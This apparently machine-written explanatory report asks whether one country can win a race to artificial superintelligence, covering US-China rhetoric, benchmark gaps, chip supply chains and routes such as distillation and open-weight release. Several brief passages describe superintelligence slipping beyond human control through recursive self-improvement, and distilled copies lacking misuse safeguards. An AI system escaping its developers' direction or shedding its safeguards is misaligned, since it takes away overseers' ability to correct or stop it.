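# Can one country win a race to artificial superintelligence, and what could its own laws change?

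## What the claim says and what it assumes

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that would far outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many politicians and AI executives describe its development as a race between countries, above all the United States and China. They claim that the first country to build it will dominate the others, that national policy will decide which country that is, and that domestic rules can only help a rival win.

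Three leading American Republicans gave blunt versions of this argument in September 2026, during a public alarm that began inside the AI industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the leading American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that AI could end humanity within the decade. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who responded on 10 September that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* reports his reasoning. Cruz said that most technology leaders put the United States about six months ahead. If the government shut the American industry down, he said, China would catch up in six months, take a large lead and leave Americans without the tools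 to defend themselves.

Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. House Speaker Mike Johnson responded on CNN on 13 September. He warned that the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Restringir IA em excesso pode beneficiar China*. He also rejected a moratorium, a legal halt to a kind of AI development, "because China will overlap us". On 14 September President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reported.

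All three men left some room for rules, so none went as far as claiming that any rule at all would lose the race. Johnson proposed a meeting between Congress and industry executives on how best to regulate, and Cruz asked for "balance". According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics.

### The terms of the argument

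A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train these models with large amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, and measure training compute in operations (FLOP). Much of the expectation that superintelligence is near rests on scaling laws, the observation that performance improves at predictable rates as models, datasets and compute grow. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal reports that many leaders of the frontier laboratories expect these laws to keep holding, in which case superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. He adds that other researchers are more sceptical, and that progress may require new kinds of model and meet unexpected bottlenecks. Researchers disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive at all, and about when.

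The word has a second use in American politics. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) notes. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled’* records him telling Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States was "the world leader in superintelligence". He was praising the AI that American firms already sell, not announcing ASI.

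A country's lead is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do now, usually measured in months. A country has a decisive strategic advantage if it is powerful enough to impose its will on all other states. Most of the dispute is about whether a lead can turn into such an advantage.

### Where the race idea came from

The best-known version of the idea of a decisive first mover comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a set of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the relevant chapter, a machine that reached strong superintelligence months before any other would have such an advantage. Those months might be long enough for it to block every potential challenger and establish a "singleton", a world order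 with a single decision-maker at the top. In the political version of the argument, a country dominates instead of the machine, which is possible only if the country can direct what it has built.

China's government set out its own ambitions in a July 2017 plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It called AI "a new focus of international competition" and aimed to build a Chinese "first-mover advantage". China would keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The government admitted that China still lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also wanted to be able to assess AI safety by 2025. These are the goals of an industrial strategy, and a country can meet all of them without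 excluding anyone else from the technology.

American technology and defence circles read the plan as a challenge. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that the country was unprepared, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to the Transformer article, after ChatGPT appeared that November, policy circles took up Bostrom's vocabulary, saying that human-level AI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read essay that a lead of only months could be decisive.

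The second Trump administration continued to describe AI development as a race but proposed a different response. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and lists the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation" first among its measures for innovation. The plan also promises stricter enforcement of export controls, the rules that require a government licence before goods, software or services go to certain foreign users. The administration therefore thought that at least one kind of regulation helps a country to win. Politicians in both parties use the language of a race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, warning that a country that falls behind China on AI "will fall behind everywhere".

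Technology companies and investors have used the argument since at least 2018 to oppose regulation and seek military spending. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that year, in hearings on Facebook's misuse of personal data, that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen later wrote, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon budget, and both won large defence contracts in the same period. Arbel and Tokson report that when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, one technology lobbyist said a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country in its race with China.

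This history is good evidence that the argument benefits those who make it, but weaker evidence that they do not believe it. Transformer acknowledges that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". It also discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, funded some of the policy work the article describes. The argument is not always used to support deregulation. Amodei has used it for years to ask for tighter export controls, and in September 2026 he wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they would have room to slow down. He and Cruz share the premise about China but draw opposite conclusions about safety at home.

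### What "winning" could mean

The speakers seldom say what the winner would win. Cruz came closest in June 2026, when he told his podcast audience that the race would decide where trillions of dollars of investment and millions of jobs go, and which country's values "will suffuse AI", as Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026) reported. The Action Plan's passages on exporting American systems and standards concern similar stakes. Winning in this sense means leading a market, which is a matter of degree, leaves the runner-up with a share, and doesn't require superintelligence. There is plenty of good evidence that market leadership is worth having, but it doesn't show that one country could dominate all the others.

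For superintelligence itself, "winning" has three distinct senses.

- Building it first. A developer in one country crosses the threshold before anyone elsewhere does.
- Keeping sole possession. Rivals remain without it, for years or for good.
- Ending up in control of the result. People in the winning country can direct the system, correct it and stop it.

Building superintelligence first would be an event with a date, like the Moon landing that the Action Plan invokes. The law professors Arbel and Tokson object that military competition in AI has no such finish line, only a continuing accumulation of capabilities that others copy. Superintelligence could be a recognisable threshold even if ordinary AI progress has none, but crossing it first would decide little if a rival crossed it soon afterwards.

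Sole possession requires much more. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting victory would require conquering the competitor, destroying its ability ever to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submits. The Los Angeles Times reports that many people in the industry instead expect the first company to master recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, to pull away so fast that nobody could catch up, making an attack unnecessary. The newspaper adds that the same process could carry the technology beyond human control.

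The slogans assume that the winner will be able to control the superintelligence it builds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Two of them expect superintelligence soon and expect it to be overwhelmingly powerful, but differ mainly on whether it can be controlled. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" believe that its operators will keep it under control, so the first country to build it gains power over all others. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect a loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop the system, so the country that built it loses along with everyone else. The third camp, the "replacement doctrine", expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power, which leaves no such prize to win. Cruz's preference for American killer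 robots makes sense only if the robots obey Americans. Trump went further on 13 September and said that winning would itself help to address the risks. That could be true if a comfortable lead gave developers time for safety work, but not if the race led them to skip it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" between humans and AI.

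Even if a country can control the system it builds, who within the country would control it remains an open question. If America wins, the winner may be an American firm. Segal points out that private firms hold most of the knowledge needed to build frontier models. American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, while Washington spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The Pentagon and Anthropic have already clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

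### Three propositions and the links they need

The claim in its full form joins three propositions:

1. One country can win.
2. That country's policy decides whether it does.
3. No domestic regulation can prevent superintelligence.

Domestic regulation means binding rules that one state makes, both safety rules for its own developers and export controls aimed at foreign ones. Johnson came close to stating the second proposition outright in March 2026, when he said that America will win if government resists "the siren song of control" and industry acts as a patriotic partner, according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*. The third proposition dates back at least to 1993, when the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that a ban would merely ensure that someone else got there first.

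Each of these propositions can be true while the others are false. One country might win through a single laboratory's discovery, even if its government's policy made no difference. Policy might shift the lead back and forth in a contest that nobody ever wins. Arbel and Tokson hold roughly this view, since they think the American lead is worth protecting but deny that it can be final. Superintelligence might also be unstoppable and soon be everywhere, so that no country wins. People combine the propositions freely. Mike Nellis, a Democratic commentator who founded and sold an AI company, attacked Cruz in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All* (2026) and called for a regulatory framework, yet he agrees with Cruz that nobody is going to un-invent the technology.

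The first and third propositions are also hard to reconcile. Those who think a national ban is futile usually reason that other countries can build whatever the banning country gives up, by copying or through their own research. If so, other countries can also build whatever the leader builds first. Strong diffusion, the spread of a capability from the first developer to others by any route, therefore defeats both a ban and a monopoly. If China needs six months to match today's American models, to use Cruz's figure, an American shutdown would forfeit the lead in six months. An American breakthrough would also stay exclusive for only about six months, unless something lengthened the gap in the meantime.

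Both propositions can be true, as in Bostrom's scenario, if rivals are close enough behind to make restraint pointless but too far behind to reach superintelligence before the winner shuts them out. In the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, the winner would use its advantage to stop all other AI programmes, by threat or by force. Anyone who asserts both propositions is therefore assuming that the lead will fall within that range and that the winner's government will be willing to use it.

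The whole claim therefore depends on a series of causal links. For one country to win in any sense stronger than arriving first:

1. It must have a real lead, and the lead must come from something that rivals cannot quickly acquire.
2. Its capabilities must spread slowly enough for the lead to survive.
3. If the lead is short, something must widen it. The main candidate is an intelligence explosion, the fast and self-reinforcing progress that would occur if AI systems did the research that improves AI systems.
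4. The technical lead must become a decisive strategic advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.

For policy to decide the winner, and for safety rules to lose the race:

5. The rules must slow the country's own developers by enough to matter against the size of the lead.
6. The country's law must leave foreign developers free to carry on. The further it reaches abroad, through chips for instance, the less restraint at home gives away.
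7. The rival must press ahead when the country holds back. If it slows down too, or if it was relying on the leader's work to copy, the loss shrinks.

For no domestic regulation to prevent superintelligence:

8. Some developer, somewhere, must be able to obtain everything that building it requires, whatever any single state forbids, and no state's restraint or pressure may bring the others to forbid it too.

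## How large the lead is and what produces it

After his summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and that others put the lead at two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He gave no source for the figure. Senator Cruz's figure of six months is closer to evaluators' measurements. Most of their 2026 results put the best public Chinese models roughly four to nine months behind the best American ones.

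### The measured gap

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The data end in December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 154 points and the best Chinese models had about 145.

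The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from the marking of school exams. CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

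p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI fitted this equation to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and compared the dates at which American and Chinese models reached the same ability. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. The strongest American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds were about twelve times better.

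In July a newer Chinese model did better, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The Beijing company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in June as an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and the hacking ability of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, then released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead. It ranked third in the world that month on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). An early joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put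 it behind the best American models, though the test covered only hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a second test, on 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The two institutes called these results preliminary and did not estimate the gap in months.

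The autumn figures conflict on whether China is catching up. In October Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, put the gap on the LiveBench benchmark at 3%, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. In late November the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese model scored 47, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In August Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 63 on the same index and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had scored 60, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported. Artificial Analysis revised the index in September, so the change from three points to 18 exaggerates how far China slipped. Ahmed also cites an Epoch estimate that the gap is six to seven months and suggests that it could reach nine.

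### Why the figures disagree

A difference in scores is a poor guide to how far ahead a country is in time. Lea's 3% is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a similar figure, 2.7%, from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Models of quite different ability get similar scores on a test when they can all solve nearly everything on it. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems in one mathematics set and GPT-5.5 solved all of them, but on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

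Developers also tune their models to well-known tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard in the industry, with many companies buying training data for the benchmarks on which they trail, and the scores can affect a developer's share price. This tuning probably explains much of the dispute over V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI's estimate of eight months deserves more trust, because CAISI settled its list of tests before it saw any results and included two that were not public. It also published its method and narrowed its own estimate when GLM-5.2 did better. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* still warns that CAISI likely has a political agenda of its own, which is a reasonable suspicion about a government office that grades a rival's products.

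Even with perfect tests, the lead in months would depend on how one counts it. Models come out at intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that an evaluator can count from the leader's model just above, count from the one just below, or fit smooth trend lines to both sides. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. It was five months behind if one counts from Gemini 3 Pro, which is slightly stronger, and more than eight months behind if one counts from GPT-5, which is slightly weaker.

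The four-month figure often cited in this debate compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports this average lag for the period since January 2026, up from three months in Epoch's previous study. According to Mint, a Mozilla report in September put it at 4.4 months. The comparison includes American open-weight models and excludes closed Chinese ones. In spring 2026 the gap between open and closed models was still nearly the same as the gap between China and the United States, because Kimi K2.6 is open-weight and outscored Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max in Epoch AI's data. The length of the lag again depends on how it is measured. Edwards and Emberson also found an average gap of eight points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September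 2024, and at that pace it takes almost seven months to rise eight points.

Trump could still be right about systems that the public cannot use. Nearly all these comparisons concern released models, and developers hold back some of their best work. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company restricted to approved users, scored 80% on PortBench in CAISI's July tests, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, Anthropic's public model at the time, and 42% for GLM-5.2. Chinese developers may also hold back strong models, and outsiders know less about them. Just Security calls American testing of Chinese models slow and sporadic, and notes that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone assessment from UK AISI. The American lead in unreleased models could therefore be a year or more, but the published tests cannot confirm it.

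At the other extreme, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years building American companies' businesses in China, puts the gap at two to three months, shorter than any of the estimates from CAISI or Epoch. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he attributes this figure to recent market data but does not explain how the gap was measured.

### Where the lead comes from

Compute is the largest American advantage. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute, although Epoch labels its Grok figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 still scored slightly higher on Epoch's index, 148.2 against 147.4. A developer six months behind can evidently reach the same level of ability with far less compute, so the large American advantage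 in compute yields only a modest lead in time.

AI developers need chips to train models, test research ideas and serve customers. Zilan Qian, a scholar at the research institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the supply of advanced chips and memory now limits Chinese developers more than anything else, and that the shortage leaves their researchers less free to experiment. She cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic used about 5% of their combined compute for post-training in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026. Post-training is the stage that turns a general text predictor into a capable assistant or agent. A developer that has only enough compute for one large training run has little left for post-training.

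Private companies buy nearly all the American chips, but both governments decide how many reach China. Washington restricts sales through export controls, which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre credit with part of the American edge. Beijing also restricts purchases, which in the case of Nvidia's H200 chip reinforced the American restriction. Graylin reports that after Washington allowed H200 exports, China's government required its companies to get approval before buying any, and that the US commerce secretary's remarks suggested none had been sold.

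Capital depends much more on private decisions, at least in the United States. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, more than twice the 2024 figure, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford's index. Government can encourage this spending through taxes and permits, but the federal government's own research budget is tiny by comparison. Chinese developers are much smaller businesses. Z.ai, for example, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Investors still value it highly. It was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion in July. Lea expects Chinese AI to stay unprofitable until perhaps 2030, because more than 1,100 language models compete there and a price war has left little margin.

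Sources disagree about the Chinese state's role in this spending. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that state policy and capital are behind the spread of Chinese open-weight models, in a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. Graylin sees mostly commercial motives. He says Alibaba gives models away to sell cloud services and DeepSeek does so to attract researchers, while the state keeps the power to direct them when it thinks vital interests are at stake. Both accounts could be true if the state subsidises companies that chose their own strategies. Either way, comparing private investment alone understates what China can spend.

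China trains a large share of the world's AI researchers, and America employs many of the best. Graylin says that about half of all AI researchers were born and educated in China. Qian cites research finding that 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Qian reports that Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of what American laboratories pay, and that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Private money funds the salaries and compute that draw researchers to the United States, but they also need visas from the government. American immigration policy could therefore damage this part of the lead faster than any company could repair it. Qian doubts that even a worse outflow of researchers would change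 the frontier soon enough to matter for a slowdown.

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and Graylin says that it adds more capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Qian replies that industry uses almost two thirds of China's supply and that China has less electricity per person than America. The second point is weak, because a data centre needs spare power at its site, whatever the national average per person. Her better argument is that extra power cannot replace missing chips. Extra power does help Chinese companies run less efficient chips, so it would matter more if China's chip supply improved. Governments have more influence over electricity than over most other inputs, because they approve power stations and transmission lines even where private companies pay for them.

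Neither country has much of an advantage in data. Qian points out that developers in both countries train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, despite the abundant data that surveillance and large internet companies are supposed to give China. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and platforms such as WeChat don't let outsiders access what their users write.

### The chip supply chain crosses borders

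Most of the compute behind the American lead comes from chips that no country could make alone. Different countries dominate different stages.

| Stage | Leading country | Main companies |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | United States | Nvidia, AMD, Google |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | Taiwan | TSMC |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | Netherlands | ASML, the only supplier |
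| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung |
| Refining of rare earths, metals used in magnets and precision equipment | China | State-owned mining groups |

Some steps in the supply chain involve more countries than the table shows. TSMC also has a factory in Arizona, the American company Micron makes high-bandwidth memory, and ASML buys its light sources from its own subsidiary in California and its mirrors from Germany. Governments have spent heavily to move more of the chain to their own countries, but a new factory takes years to build and even longer to run well, so the chain is more or less fixed over the course of a six-month lead.

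China has gone furthest in trying to build the whole supply chain itself, because American restrictions have left it little choice. Graylin puts Chinese chips one to two generations behind the best Western ones and says Chinese companies have already trained some models on them. He expects the restrictions to speed up China's effort to supply itself. But China still has no source of extreme ultraviolet machines, so it must make its best chips with older equipment at greater cost.

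China also has leverage over other countries through its rare earth exports. CBS News reports that Beijing restricted them in 2025 in response to American tariffs, cutting the supply to the United States and others. A year later, the White House was still negotiating for shipments to return to "appropriate levels".

The phrase "a single national actor" therefore describes the American side poorly. The American lead in compute belongs to a group of countries. US policy can help or hurt it, but the United States can preserve it only with the cooperation of the governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Each of these could slow American AI by withholding a component, and a war over Taiwan would cut off American developers' main source of advanced chips. The leading developers are also hard to assign to a single country. Epoch's table of models, for example, lists Google DeepMind,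 which has its headquarters in London, under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

None of these partners looks able to win the race on its own. Its monopoly on lithography gives the Netherlands the power to block others' progress, but not the data centres, capital or researchers to train a frontier model. Stanford's index counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China. France has a serious developer in Mistral, whose Medium 3 model scored about 135 on Epoch's index in May 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 147. At the pace the frontier has moved since, that was a gap of about ten months. These data are old, and a well-funded European or Gulf project might do better. A third country can also start from an open-weight Chinese model, as the American software company Cursor did when it built its coding model on Kimi K2.5. This is a cheap way to stay close to the frontier,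 but a country that builds on other people's released models will rarely be first.

### Whether the two countries are in the same race

A lead at the frontier is worth most to a country if the competition is over the frontier. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) describes the United States as running sprints and China as running a marathon. Kahl and Mitre count at least five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They see the United States as narrowly ahead in innovation but far less secure in bringing AI into the armed forces, the economy and other countries' infrastructure. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries would do better to avoid.

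There is good evidence that China is strong in adoption. It accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. Graylin reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed 700 million downloads and that developers have built more than 180,000 derivative models from them. In April 2026, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, were Chinese. Price explains much of this popularity. In August, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Opus 5 cost $2.34, though their scores were only three points apart. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that even American companies have widely adopted Chinese models, and it concluded that the United States has no open-weight alternative competitive on both price and performance.

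Graylin uses game theory to argue that America has chosen the wrong contest. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but either can catch a hare alone. He compares superintelligence to the stag and practical uses of AI to hares. On his account, the United States is pursuing superintelligence by itself and risks ending up with nothing while China benefits from practical uses. But the analogy assumes that one country can't reach superintelligence alone. Those who believe in a decisive first mover think one country can, and that the other will then have no say over the practical uses. Graylin gives reasons to doubt them that don't depend on the analogy.

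If superintelligence is only a few years away and would give its owner the power that believers expect, a country could trail in everything else, including market share in chatbots and cheap coding models, and still dominate once it had the system. Qian's argument is narrower and assumes nothing about superintelligence. She argues that many of the strengths people cite when they say China is winning, such as electricity and the use of open-weight models, are not critical to progress at the frontier, so they are poor evidence that China would overtake the United States during a slowdown.

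This reply is sound, but it depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it is decades away or never comes, the country that puts ordinary AI to work in its factories and offices will have gained more than the one that led the benchmarks by six months. Adoption might matter even if superintelligence arrives soon. Revenue from customers could pay for the compute for the next model, although the Chinese price war has kept popular models from earning much profit so far. A superintelligent system would also need factories and laboratories to do much in the physical world, so a country with more robots and electricity would have an advantage in using one, even if another country had built it first.

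The two races also overlap more than the metaphors imply. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all release models that they compare with the best American ones, and Chinese developers have strong commercial reasons to keep up. American companies earn their revenue from customers who want useful products. Rapley notes that Chinese AI does not appear close to the recursive self-improvement that Amodei describes. China may emphasise cheap, widely used models partly because it lacks the chips for anything else. If so, it could change its choice of race as soon as it gets more chips.

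## How capability spreads from the leader to others

A follower can avoid repeating some of the leader's work by working out the leader's methods or reading about them, training its own model on the leader's outputs, downloading a model its developer has released, or stealing one. The speed of these four routes determines how long an American breakthrough would stay exclusive, and American law can slow some of them far more than others.

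### Published research and rediscovery

Rediscovery is the hardest route to block because the follower needs no access to the leader. Once one company shows a new level of ability is possible, others know the effort is worthwhile and can often guess the method. Published papers and employees who change jobs provide some of the details. The follower avoids many of the leader's failed approaches, but it must still find the compute, data and engineers for training.

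American developers publish much less than they used to. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) pointed out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. They concluded that new algorithms were spreading mainly through leaks, job moves and parallel invention.

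Secrecy hasn't stopped Chinese developers from greatly reducing the compute they need to train capable models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, using less training compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one was more capable, though Alibaba trained it with about a tenth of the compute. American companies accuse both DeepSeek and Alibaba of distillation, so the two may not have achieved these reductions purely through rediscovery. But China also has many researchers who can make their own discoveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that in a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI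 conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that it cheaply acquires part of the other's ability. The follower sends the stronger model many difficult prompts, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce answers like the rest. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took only 3% of the compute to train.

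The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that Chinese developers buy access to its Claude models through resellers because Anthropic doesn't sell it in China. In February 2026 the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that Chinese developers no longer just copied its models' written reasoning. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI described pipelines that also generate new training data, clean it on a large scale and tune the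 developers' models towards preferred answers.

The campaigns grew after these disclosures. EconoTimes gives the figures that Anthropic published in September, which cover different lengths of time.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
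| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound".

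It is much less clear how far distillation explains China's progress. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial", but the company couldn't quantify them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Hindustan Times' *How China is threatening US national security through AI theft* cites the boldest estimate, which the New York Post got from an anonymous source close to Anthropic. The source said China was six to nine months behind and would be more than 18 months behind without distillation. Anthropic has an interest in a high figure and the source gave no method, so this is weak evidence for the size of the effect. The volume of traffic is better evidence that Chinese developers find distillation worth paying for. Thinking Machines, an American company, also reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate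 early training data for its own model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

A developer can't get far past the leader by distillation alone, because the copy learns only what the leader's model can already do. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards against misuse. A follower can distil only a model it can query, so if an American company built superintelligence and kept it for internal use, rivals would have no outputs to train on. But the company would also give up the revenue from selling access to it.

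### Open-weight release

A follower gets far more from an open-weight release than from distillation. It gets the whole model, which it can run on its own chips, retrain for its own purposes and strip of safeguards. The developer can't take the model back or watch how people use it. But the follower doesn't get the training data, most of the methods or the ability to build the next model, and it still needs a lot of compute to serve many users.

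The best-known open-weight model of 2023 was American. Meta released the parameters of Llama 2 that July for research and commercial use. By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so open releases were spreading capability from China to others, including American companies. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 forced Washington to argue all at once about policy questions it had left open for a year.

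Open-weight models matter most for countries and groups that could never train a frontier model themselves. These models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so nearly everyone with enough chips can run a model that matches the recent frontier, no matter who reaches the next one first.

### Theft of weights or methods

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once without paying for any training, but needs chips to run the model. Stolen code or training methods are less useful at first, because the thief still needs chips to do the training, but they also help with the next model.

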